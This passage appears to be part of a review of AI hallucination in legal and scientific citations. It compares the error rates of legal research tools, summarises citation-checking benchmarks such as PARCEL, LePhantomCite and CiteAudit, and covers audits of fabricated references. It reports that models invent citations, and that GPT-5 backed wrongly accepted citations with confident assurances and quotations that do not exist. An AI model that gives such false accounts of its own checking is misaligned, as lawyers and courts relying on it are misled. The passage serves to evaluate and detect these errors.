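The researchers graded every answer by hand. They first decided whether it was correct, incorrect or a refusal, and then whether a correct answer's citations supported it. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded, meaning that it was correct but its citations didn't support it. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. A fourth grader, who had only the written instructions, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of them, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.77.

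| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19–20% | 62% | about 17% | about 45% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41–42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows that the two tools with a 17% hallucination rate are not equally reliable. Ask Practical Law AI avoided many errors by not giving a complete answer. GPT-4, working without a database, hallucinated more often than any of the three tools. Among direct answers alone, however, the two Thomson Reuters products were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

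Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a single error is enough for an answer to count as a hallucination. If errors were spread evenly at Lexis's rate per word, about 26% of answers as long as Westlaw's would contain at least one. Length could therefore explain roughly half the gap between the two tools' hallucination rates. With 202 questions, each rate has a margin of error of 5 or 6 percentage points.

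### Why a lawyer had to read the case

One Lexis+ AI answer about car searches in California states that if a driver cannot produce identification, police may search the places where the driver could have hidden a wallet. It adds that the court upheld such a search in *Arturo D.*, and it cites *People v. Lopez*, 8 Cal. 5th 353.

*Lopez* overruled *Arturo D.*, so the citation does not support the answer, and the rule itself is out of date. But *Lopez* is a real case, and the name and citation match. It deals with the same rule, so a search for the answer's key terms would probably find them in the opinion. A lawyer who checked whether *Lopez* is still good law would also find no problem. Looking up the later history of *Arturo D.* would have exposed the error, but the answer gives a citation only for *Lopez*.

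A grounded judge with only the cited opinion could in principle detect this error, unlike the one in the *Reynolds* answer. Magesh and colleagues give errors like the one in *Reynolds* as a reason for not using automatic graders. Inapplicable authority, meaning a source that is overruled or from the wrong court, jurisdiction or statute, contributed to 38% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 23% of Westlaw's. Westlaw's most common problem was faulty reasoning about the documents it had found, which contributed to 61% of its hallucinations.

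Some Westlaw answers stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, so the reader had nothing to look up. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool removes citations to cases that Westlaw has marked as no longer good law, but leaves the statements that rely on those cases.

### The dispute over the 17% to 33%

Part of the disagreement is about the word "hallucination". After the test, LexisNexis said it had promised only that all linked citations were free of hallucinations, not that the tool was perfect, which amounts to a claim that each link leads to a real document. Magesh and colleagues reply that, by this standard, a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question and still be hallucination-free. They also mention a report that in 2024 Lexis+ AI cited cases dated 2025, so the tool may not have met even this narrow standard.

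Thomson Reuters refused three requests to test the Westlaw tool and agreed only after the researchers had published their first results. Those results covered Ask Practical Law AI, which searches articles by the company's own lawyers rather than case law. This is a good reason not to treat its 62% rate of incomplete answers as typical of legal AI, although Thomson Reuters marketed the underlying collection for general legal research.

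The most serious objection is that the questions were harder than a lawyer's usual ones. Magesh and colleagues accept that their rates do not estimate how often the tools fail in ordinary use, because only the vendors know what their customers ask. They chose difficult questions because lawyers most need research on those and the vendors had claimed to have solved the problem. Their results are strong evidence against that claim, but they do not show that a typical user gets a false answer one time in six.

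The rates are also old. Lexis+ AI's answers changed during the study, and soon afterwards LexisNexis released a second-generation version, which the researchers did not test. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, from 2026, still gives 17% to 33% in the present tense as the rate for such systems, although that range is more accurately the rate for three products in spring 2024.

### False citations in drafted documents

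Liu and colleagues provide newer figures, though for ChatGPT rather than legal research tools. They gave 92 prompts to eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The prompts asked for documents like those in which courts had found false citations. The models produced more than 8,000 citations, and the researchers looked up all of them in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database.

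| Model | False citations |
|---|---|
| Early GPT-3.5 models | about 25% |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 1.23% |
| GPT-5.1, late 2025 | 6.57% |

A citation counted as false only if the case did not exist or had a different name, so the *Lopez* answer would have passed. These rates are therefore minimums, and they can't be compared with the 17% to 33% rates, which are based on whole answers and include errors of substance.

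Liu and colleagues conclude that newer models are no longer consistently better. The rise in error rate from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 is statistically significant (p = 0.001), but GPT-4o had the lowest rate of the eight models, which makes a later rise more likely. The experiment also ends in late 2025, so it does not cover the models of 2026.

Low error rates per citation can still produce many faulty documents. The models averaged about 11 citations per document, and newer models gave more than older ones. If errors were independent, a document with 11 citations would have about a 53% chance of containing at least one false citation at GPT-5.1's rate, compared with 13% at GPT-4o's. Errors probably cluster in certain documents, so the true share of documents with a false citation would be lower. GPT-4o cited less famous cases than GPT-3.5 did, which are harder to verify.

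These figures are also base rates for an automatic checker, whose precision is lower when the base rate is lower. A detector with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.10 would have a precision of 0.75 on citations from the early GPT-3.5 models, 0.10 on those from GPT-4o and 0.39 on those from GPT-5.1.

### Court cases with false citations

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known count of false citations that reached a court, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, plus a few in which AI use remained unconfirmed. An early entry is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which New York lawyers cited at least six cases that ChatGPT had invented. When the court asked about the cases, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them $5,000.

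The database had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Coverage is best for the United States. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, counts 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the United Kingdom.

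Liu and colleagues describe the number of such filings as growing steadily, but it seems to be falling in Charlotin's latest figures. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. The newest figures will probably rise, because Charlotin seems to be adding older decisions as well as new ones. The database grew by 879 cases between May and November, more than the roughly 700 expected from the quarterly figures.

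Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and considers the total small. No one knows how many filings used AI or how many false citations went unnoticed, so it is hard to know how small. The count also overrepresents errors that are easy to prove, because a judge can establish in minutes that a case does not exist but has to read a real case to find that a brief misdescribes it.

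*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a brief from the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*. After opponents complained of made-up quotations, the lawyers admitted that they had revised the brief with AI and had not verified its citations. The corrected version they filed removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. A checker that looked only for non-existent cases and false quotations would have passed that version.

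## Automatic checking of legal citations

To catch the false descriptions in the *Leiske* brief, a checker has to obtain each cited opinion and then decide whether it supports the statement that cites it. Two benchmarks from 2026 test different amounts of this work. PARCEL tests only the second step, because the judge is given the court's full opinion. LePhantomCite tests both, because the judge is given only an excerpt from a brief and has to find the sources. General-purpose judges made few errors on PARCEL and many on LePhantomCite. There is very little evidence on judges trained for law.

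### How PARCEL makes its claims

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, built PARCEL from 85 decisions that New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, issued in 2024 and 2025. Its claims imitate explanatory parentheticals, the short notes that lawyers put in brackets after a citation to say what the case decided, such as "(holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense)". A language model wrote the claims. Lawyers nearly always cite a case because it helps them, so real briefs would supply too few false claims for a test.

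1. Gemini 3 Flash extracted more than 700 parentheticals from 85 real briefs. Demir and Canbaz dropped quotations and simple factual notes and kept 180 as examples of style.
2. A model read each court decision and wrote up to ten claims that the decision supports, 849 in all.
3. With the full decision in view, the model then turned these into false claims of seven kinds.

The finished set has 3,396 claims. A quarter are Supported, half are Refuted (the opinion contradicts them), and a quarter are Not Found (the opinion neither supports nor contradicts them). Each judge received a whole opinion and one claim and had to choose a label. The accuracy columns below are averages calculated from the published scores of seven judges.

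| Kind of false claim | Label | What the model changes | Accuracy, all judges | Accuracy without Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped entity | Refuted | Replaces a name or statute with another from the same opinion | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Reversed outcome | Refuted | Turns "affirmed" into "reversed", for example | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Changed condition | Refuted | Turns "admissible if" into "admissible regardless of", for example | 0.97 | 0.97 |
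| Swapped authorship | Refuted | Credits the majority's holding to a dissent, or the reverse | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Phantom citation | Not Found | Adds a relevant precedent that the opinion never cites | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Unaddressed argument | Not Found | Describes the court as declining to address an argument that the opinion never discusses | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Missing detail | Not Found | Adds a plausible fact that the opinion omits, such as the length of a sentence | 0.83 | 0.89 |

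Demir and Canbaz call phantom citations the hardest kind of error, mostly because Llama labelled only 24% of them correctly. For the other six judges, phantom citations, unaddressed arguments and swapped authorship were about equally difficult. Phantom citations are also the easiest to catch without a language model, because a program can search the opinion for the case name.

### Accepting claims that the opinion does not support

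Accuracy treats all mistakes alike, but the worst mistake for a lawyer is to accept a false claim. Demir and Canbaz therefore report the false entailment rate,

FER = P(judge answers "Supported" | the correct label is Refuted or Not Found).

If any answer other than "Supported" counts as a flag, FER is 1 minus recall. A judge that rejected every claim would have an FER of zero, so FER needs to be read alongside the share of supported claims that a judge accepts. That share was 89% for Llama and at least 98% for the other judges.

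| Judge | Accuracy | FER, all false claims | FER, Refuted | FER, Not Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "Refuted" every time | 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.97 | 3.5% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.95 | 4.4% | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.94 | 4.0% | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.93 | 6.2% | 3.0% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.90 | 10.0% | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.90 | 9.0% | 6.7% | 13.4% |
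| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 19.2% | 4.4% | 48.8% |

On average, the judges accepted 15.4% of the unsupported claims but only 4.3% of the contradicted ones. Contradicted claims may be easier to reject because a judge needs to find only one conflicting sentence in the opinion, whereas it has to check the whole opinion to establish that a claim has no support. Llama again accounts for part of the difference. Without it, the averages are 9.9% and 4.3%, and for Gemini 3 Flash the two rates are almost the same.

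Some differences in accuracy do not matter to a lawyer. GLM-4.7 mislabelled 21% of the Not Found claims, but it labelled more than half of those "Refuted", so it would still have flagged them. Its accuracy is three points lower than that of Gemini 3 Flash, but its FER is only half a point higher.

The judges also raised few false alarms, rejecting an average of 2.2% of the supported claims. If 5% of claims were false, that rate and the average recall of 92% would give a precision of about 0.69, well above GPT-4o's on MedHallu at the same base rate. This estimate is probably too optimistic for real briefs. A model wrote the supported claims from the text of the opinion, so they are likely to be closer to the opinion's wording than a lawyer's description would be.

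Demir and Canbaz suggest combining several judges, because only eight claims were misjudged by all seven. But 158 claims were misjudged by at least four, so a strict majority vote would be right 95.3% of the time, below the 97% that Gemini 3 Flash achieved alone.

### A claim that is true in law but absent from the opinion

Some of the 27 claims that at least six judges got wrong have doubtful labels. One describes an appeal from a conviction for "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The opinion never uses those words. It states only that a jury could rationally have found that the defendant violated section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law, which covers that offence. The official label is Not Found, but judges frequently answered "Supported".

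Demir and Canbaz regard this as knowledge leakage, meaning that the judges relied on what they learned in training when they should have used the text. Demir and Canbaz accept that the description is legally accurate.

Most lawyers would probably reject the label. A section number identifies an offence, and parentheticals are normally used to describe such an offence in plain English. The description would not mislead anyone about the case. Unlike PARCEL's rule, MedCite's guidelines expected a judge to use medical knowledge. If PARCEL's rule is stricter than the legal profession's, a judge that applies the profession's standard will lose points, which is another case of concept shift.

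Relying on a judge's background knowledge is still risky because it can be wrong or out of date, as it would be if the judge still treated *Casey* as good law. Supplying the text of the statute along with the opinion would solve the problem here, because the judge could then check the description without relying on that knowledge.

The "unaddressed argument" claims are open to a similar objection. If an opinion never mentions an argument, it is nearly true that the court declined to address it, although "declined" suggests that someone raised it. Demir and Canbaz do not mention a lawyer checking the labels, so the number of doubtful labels is unknown. A few dozen would hardly change Llama's score, but they could change the ranking of the best judges, which made only 100 to 200 errors each.

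### Whether the best judge wrote the claims

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy, and it also extracted the real parentheticals used as examples. Demir and Canbaz say only that "the model" wrote the claims, which was probably Gemini 3 Flash too.

If the same model writes the test claims and judges them, its score is likely to be too high. Suppose the model overlooks a sentence in a long opinion and, to create an unsupported claim, adds a detail that the sentence contains. The claim is then wrongly labeled Not Found. When the model judges the claim, it may well overlook the sentence again and be marked correct, while a more careful judge that finds the sentence is marked wrong.

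The results fit this explanation. Gemini 3 Flash labelled 95% of the Not Found claims correctly, compared with 86% for the next best judge, but GLM-4.7 and Kimi both did slightly better on Refuted claims. However, a judge that was good at noticing missing support would produce the same pattern. Having a second model write another set of claims would settle which explanation is right. The broader finding holds either way, because three judges from other developers had an accuracy of 0.93 to 0.95.

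### The right case but the wrong page

PARCEL's claims are short, and each false one differs from the opinion in a specific way. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) used real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs, and changed only the citations in the lawyers' and judges' text. The easiest version of the test replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, and the hardest changed only the page number within the same case. The AI judge received the paragraph and the text of the cited page, and had to decide whether the page supported the statement.

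The table gives results in per cent for five of the 14 model configurations tested, all of them general-purpose. False alarms are valid citations that the judge rejected.

| Judge | Wrong case caught, opinions | Wrong page caught, opinions | False alarms, opinions | Wrong page caught, briefs | False alarms, briefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 60.6 | 34.9 | 79.6 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5 | 99.6 | 55.5 | 11.6 | 77.0 | 14.4 |
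| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.8 | 59.8 | 13.1 | 82.0 | 14.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2 | 36.5 | 4.1 | 54.0 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 56.3 | 11.0 | 82.7 | 11.9 |

Every configuration caught at least 93% of citations to the wrong case. Recall on wrong page numbers was 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. GPT-4o had the highest recall on opinions, but it also rejected a third of the valid citations. The figures for briefs are rough because at most 145 citations in that set include a page number that could be changed.

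In one example, a court opinion quotes the rule that "statements must be analyzed in context" and cites page 364 of an earlier decision about bonds for a casino. Verma changed the page to 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the altered citation and wrote that the page "explicitly says" something similar, giving a quotation that is not on the page. GPT-5 gave a similar assurance for about two-thirds of the wrong citations it missed, so a lawyer cannot rely on its explanations to find its mistakes.

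An ordinary text search would have caught many of these misses. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for a passage that quoted the case, the quoted words were absent from that page 92% of the time.

Verma also tried a stricter prompt, telling the judges to look for quoted words on the page and not to accept a citation merely because the topic matched. Recall on wrong pages rose for every judge, but so did false alarms, and Verma concludes that the prompt made the judges more sceptical in general but no more selective. This conclusion fits Gemini 2.5 Flash well, since its recall on court opinions rose by 19 points and its false-alarm rate by 25, but it fits Claude Opus 4.6 poorly, since its recall rose from 36.5% to 51.5% while its false-alarm rate rose only from 4.1% to 5.1%.

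Changing the page number does not always make a citation false, because a court may repeat the same point a few pages later. Three legal analysts checked 23 citations from each collection and agreed with the expected labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Even if 12% of the wrong-page labels were mistaken, a perfect judge would score about 88% on opinions, well above the best result.

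In a smaller experiment, Verma replaced a cited opinion with a case that the opinion had distinguished or criticized. For court opinions, every judge caught a larger share of these substitutions than of wrong pages, although each set had fewer than 40 items. This result does not support Verma's suggestion that such substitutions may be harder to detect.

### How LePhantomCite's search agent works

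In LePhantomCite, Liu and colleagues do not give the judge an opinion or page. The test has 1,300 excerpts. Of these, 300 are the model-written case holdings described in the previous section, and 1,000 come from 245 briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before AI-written briefs were a concern. Half of the 1,000 contain planted errors. The 1,300 excerpts contain 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 have one of five types of error.

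| Error type | Number | How the researchers made it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 158 | Invented a series of law reports, with random volume and page numbers |
| Wrong case name | 189 | Took the name or the citation from another real case |
| Wrong page number | 177 | Chose an earlier page of the same opinion |
| Misquotation | 167 | Replaced one or two quoted words with synonyms |
| False description | 416 | Altered the stated holding, or used a false holding that a model had written |

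The non-existent citations are unrealistically easy to detect. One refers to "Cal. Rptr. 4th", a series that does not exist, so a checker with a list of real series could reject it without looking up the case. ChatGPT's invented citations usually name a real series.

Liu and colleagues tested five models as search agents, which choose their own next step.

1. The agent lists every citation, quotation and holding in the excerpt and marks each as pending.
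2. It takes one of eight actions. It can look up a citation in CourtListener, search CourtListener by keyword, search the web, open an opinion, search its text, read selected lines, take notes, or reason about what it has found.
3. It updates the list, marking items as correct, hallucinated or still pending, and then chooses another action.
4. It stops when it has finished or after 30 steps, and returns the passages it considers false.

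One excerpt cites *Walters v. Benedict College* by its Westlaw number, 2006 WL 644442. GPT-5 looked up the citation in CourtListener and found nothing. It then searched the web, found a federal court document that cites the same case and number, and marked the citation as correct.

### What the agents caught

Each model also checked the excerpts without search tools. A sixth system, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, managed searches with its own software and had access to the web and CourtListener. The test portion has 390 excerpts, and all figures are percentages.

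| Judge | Precision, with search | Recall, with search | F1, with search | Precision, no search | Recall, no search | F1, no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40.8 | 84.4 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 58.2 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9 | 65.0 | 40.0 | 45.9 | 31.5 | 37.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.1 | 55.1 | 30.5 | 14.9 | 30.7 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9 | 66.9 | 27.0 | 25.3 | 43.5 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0 | 41.1 | 18.6 | 14.6 | 35.1 | 20.7 |
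| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1 | 62.8 | 68.8 | | | |

About a quarter of the citations contain an error, so a checker that flagged every citation along with the passage around it would have an F1 of roughly 39%. Only GPT-5 and Claude Code score clearly higher. Liu and colleagues tested five models both with and without search. Search raised recall for all five but lowered precision for three, and F1 fell for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-8B.

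GPT-5 and Claude Code suit different uses because GPT-5 misses fewer errors but raises more false flags. More than half of GPT-5's flags are wrong. By a rough calculation from the published figures, it raised about 38 false flags for every 100 correct citations, compared with about 6 for Claude Code. If only 5% of a brief's citations were wrong, about one in ten of GPT-5's flags and one in three of Claude Code's would point to a real error. The comparison does not show which model is better at judging citations, because the two systems also used different search software.

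Some of GPT-5's misses had little to do with legal ability. In about 37% of them, it ran out of steps before checking the citation, often after repeating a search that had already failed. Another 31% came from failures such as stopping early or returning an answer in the wrong format. These problems would be worse with a whole brief, since the longest one Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000 citations.

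GPT-5 also found more than ten mistakes by the original lawyers, including *Fuentes v. Shervin* instead of *Fuentes v. Shevin*. Liu and colleagues added these to the list of errors. The correction slightly favours GPT-5 because they found the mistakes by reviewing only its apparent false alarms.

### Recall by type of error

The next table gives recall in per cent for four of the systems, all with search.

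| Error type | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100.0 | 93.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Wrong case name | 100.0 | 83.8 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| Misquotation | 95.2 | 71.7 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| False description | 83.2 | 66.4 | 48.9 | 60.3 |
| Wrong page number | 52.8 | 3.6 | 50.9 | 18.9 |

In Liu and colleagues' results, wrong page numbers had the lowest recall for five of the six systems. The exception, Qwen3.6-27B, had nearly equal scores for wrong page numbers and false descriptions. These results contradict their conclusion that false descriptions are the hardest errors for every system to detect.

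False descriptions matter more in practice than wrong page numbers, because they can change the outcome of a case, while a wrong page number wastes a reader's time. Excluding wrong page numbers raises recall to about 91% for GPT-5 and 74% for Claude Code. The planted misquotations are less serious than most because they use synonyms that keep the original meaning.

### When the source is missing

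About 20% of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. CourtListener also lacked about 10% of the citations in the briefs that Liu and colleagues collected, mostly those with numbers from the commercial databases Westlaw and Lexis. Even a checker that made no reading errors would have to leave many of these citations undecided.

Some models appeared to treat a missing record as proof that the case was invented. The test excerpts contain 132 genuine citations that a CourtListener lookup does not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, Qwen3.6-27B 62.1%, GPT-5 25.0% and Claude Code 10.9%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 through other sources and left 33 undecided. Although the missing records are a problem of access, all the agents could have searched elsewhere or withheld judgment, so the wide range of false alarms reflects differences in skill.

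LePhantomCite rewards accepting citations with Westlaw numbers more than a real court would. The researchers altered only citations that CourtListener contains, so every citation with a Westlaw number in the test is genuine. In *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive*, a 2025 case, a lawyer cited a decision as 2019 WL 1396975, a number that belongs to a different case. Claude Code might have missed this error, because when a Westlaw number was not in CourtListener, it tended to look for the opinion by its content, which does not confirm the number.

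Some models appear in more than one of the three benchmarks, so comparing the benchmarks gives a rough idea of how much access matters. The table shows the share of errors these models caught.

| Judge | Error | With the source supplied | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | False claim about a case | 90% (PARCEL) | 60% (LePhantomCite) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | False claim about a case | 91% (PARCEL) | 51% (LePhantomCite) |
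| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Wrong page in a brief | 75% (Verma) | 19% (LePhantomCite) |
| GPT-5 | Wrong page in a brief | 77% (Verma) | 53% (LePhantomCite) |

The errors come from different documents, and the judges in LePhantomCite also had to pick out the faulty passage, so the gaps do not measure the effect of access alone. A direct test would rerun the same models on LePhantomCite's excerpts with the correct opinions supplied. The third column also shows that lack of access is only part of the problem, because GPT-5 missed almost a quarter of the wrong pages in briefs even when it was given the cited page.

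Better access to court opinions depends partly on policy. US opinions are in the public domain, but no single free service has all of them, and Liu and colleagues report that commercial databases can charge up to $100 per query. People without a lawyer are the most affected, since they rarely have a subscription. In Canada, the free database CanLII has nearly complete coverage of cases since 2001.

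CourtListener also does not record whether a decision is still good law. None of the three benchmarks tests for this, so their scores do not show whether a judge would catch outdated law like that in Lexis+ AI's *Reynolds* and *Lopez* answers.

### Judges trained for law

All the judges in these three benchmarks are general-purpose models. The only direct evidence on a law-trained judge comes from *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026), which tested 21 models without giving them any sources. One of them, SaulLM-54B, had further training on legal text.

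In one task, the model reads a short legal analysis with a single citation and decides whether the citation is correct. The incorrect citations have the wrong volume, page or series of law reports. SaulLM scored 75.6 out of 100, while the other 20 models scored between 41 and 59.

The marking gives partial credit, so these scores are not accuracies. A model earns 5 points for accepting a correct citation and 2 for wrongly rejecting one. On an altered citation, it earns 5 points for finding and correcting the error, 2 for finding it without the right correction, and 1 for missing it. If half the citations are correct, always answering "no error" would score 60, and always claiming an error without correcting it would score 40. SaulLM is therefore the only model that scored higher than it would have by always giving the same answer, and many of the others scored about what they would have by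 rejecting nearly every citation.

This is a promising result for legal training. A model cannot work out by reasoning that a case is in volume 973 and not 972, so SaulLM may have memorized citations from its training text. But the result comes from one model, and the comparison does not include Mixtral, the general-purpose model from which SaulLM's developers built it. SaulLM's recall is also limited, as it scored less than 4 out of 100 when asked to name the cases that a court had cited.

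SaulLM had no such advantage in a second task, where the model decides whether a named case is the right authority for a legal principle. It scored 82.1 and came tenth, while Mistral-7B, a much smaller general-purpose model, came first with 96.1. The task may need little legal knowledge, because the question in the published example names the correct case before asking whether the writer can cite a different one. A model could find the error by comparing the two names.

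Other legal work gives little reason to trust general-purpose AI judges with broader assessments. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. AI judges often gave the models' written judgments different marks from the official examining committee. None of the three candidate models had been adapted to law, although one was trained mainly on Polish text.

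Neither study tests grounded detection by a judge model specialized for law. In medicine, the largest gains came from training on the checking task itself, as with Med-V1. LePhantomCite includes about 900 training excerpts, but Liu and colleagues do not report training a judge model on them.

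## False references and false statements in scientific writing

A reference in a scientific paper, like a citation in a legal brief, can be wrong in two ways. The cited work may not exist with the stated title and authors, or it may exist but the statement about it may be false. Confirming that the work exists is little evidence that the statement is true. Jin and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave PubMed IDs for real articles, but those articles rarely seemed to support the models' claims.

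### How many references are invented

The best-known count of fabricated references comes from an audit that Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University published in *The Lancet* in May 2026. It covers 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), an automated system looked up each reference's identifier and compared the record with the citation. It then searched for the mismatched references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and classed a reference as fabricated only if none of them contained it. The system checked 97.1 million references and flagged 4,046 as fabricated, in 2,810 papers. Its precision was 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 may be real.

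Two smaller studies added manual checks. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from three leading language processing conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) examined papers on computing education, including some from the SIGCSE Technical Symposium.

| Papers | Period | Share with at least one invented reference |
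|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | 2023 | 0.04% (1 in 2,828) |
| Biomedical papers | 2025 | 0.22% (1 in 458) |
| Biomedical papers | First seven weeks of 2026 | 0.36% (1 in 277) |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP | 2024 | 0.28% (20 papers) |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP | 2025 | 2.59% (275 papers) |
| SIGCSE Technical Symposium | 2026 | 2.3% |

The fields may differ less than the table suggests, because the studies used different methods. Topaz and colleagues checked only references that had an identifier, about 77%. A language model that invents a paper may give no identifier, so many invented references were probably among the 28 million left out. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) also notes that the audit estimated precision but not recall. Sakai and colleagues' count is a minimum too, because they checked only references that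 mentioned an ACL conference or the preprint server arXiv.

A different method gives a much higher figure for biomedicine. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, tried to match the titles of 111 million references from four collections of papers. They did not treat every failed match as an invention, since some matches had always failed. Instead they estimated

share invented = share unmatched now − share unmatched before language models came into wide use.

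By August 2025, this excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical papers. It was 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law. Zhao and colleagues project a total of 146,932 invented references for 2025. They estimate 8,140 for PubMed Central in August alone, twice what Topaz and colleagues found in three years.

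Topaz and colleagues' rate for late 2025 is about one in 7,700 checked references, while 0.27% is one in 370. The missing identifiers could explain much of this twentyfold gap. Zhao and colleagues' estimate would be too high if authors now cite more real works that databases do not index, although a final Google Scholar search should have caught many of those. It would be too low if many invented references use the title of a real work, because the check required only titles to match.

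Neither study can prove that a language model wrote a particular reference. CIDRAP reports that Topaz and colleagues also consider paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, as a possible cause. The timing is consistent with language models being a cause, and Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in subfields where abstracts show more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44).

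Peer review removes few of these references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and found that 85.3% of those references remained. This figure somewhat overstates peer review's failure, because some unmatched references are real. Publishers also rarely correct these papers after publication. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers that Topaz and colleagues identified.

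### How a reference checker decides

Most checkers split a reference into title, authors, venue and year, search a database for the closest real works, and then decide whether the match is good enough. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, describe a simple version. A language model extracts the fields, and the tool searches Semantic Scholar, a free index of more than 200 million papers. It scores each candidate from 0 to 100 on how well the title (t), authors (a) and journal (j) match:

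S = 0.60t + 0.25a + 0.15j.

A reference is labelled "verified" if its best candidate scores 80 or more, "partial" from 60 to 79 and "likely hallucinated" below 60.

Suppose a model attaches invented authors to a real title, and the journal is a half match. The tool scores the reference 60 + 0 + 7.5 = 67.5 and labels it "partial". It can never label such a reference "likely hallucinated", because an exact title match alone is worth 60 points. If the extraction step finds no authors, the tool uses the title score in place of the author score, so the same reference scores 92.5 and passes as verified.

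Neralla and colleagues tested the tool on 100 references that human checkers had confirmed as false, all from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. It labelled 66 "likely hallucinated", 28 "partial" and 6 "verified". They attribute its success mainly to author mismatches, but title mismatches also played a large part. Average author scores were 4 for "likely hallucinated", 8 for "partial" and 60 for "verified", while average title scores were 46, 94 and 99. Author scores therefore separate the verified references from the partial ones, while title scores separate the partial ones from the likely hallucinated ones. The test included no genuine references, so the false positive rate is unknown.

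### CiteAudit

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a four-stage checker that searches more widely, along with a benchmark that includes genuine references.

1. A model reads the PDF and extracts the fields of each reference.
2. The system compares the reference with those it has already verified, and accepts it at once if the numerical representations of the two are similar enough (a cosine similarity above 0.92).
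3. Otherwise it searches the web, and a judge, Gemini 3 Flash, compares each field with the pages found. If every field is consistent, the reference passes.
4. If not, the system looks for the official record in sources such as Google Scholar and publishers' sites, and the judge decides again.

The second stage may be a weak point, because a reference with one altered author might be similar enough to its correct version to pass without any comparison of the fields.

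The benchmark has two parts. The first has 3,586 genuine references and 2,500 in which Shi and colleagues planted errors, for example by replacing a technical term in the title, removing an author or changing the year. The second has 467 naturally occurring errors and 2,889 genuine references from scholarly manuscripts and records. The table gives percentages calculated from the published counts.

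| Checker | Planted errors caught | Genuine references flagged, planted set | Natural errors caught | Genuine references flagged, natural set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 97.1 | 3.8 | 95.1 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4 | 0.0 | 78.4 | 47.7 |
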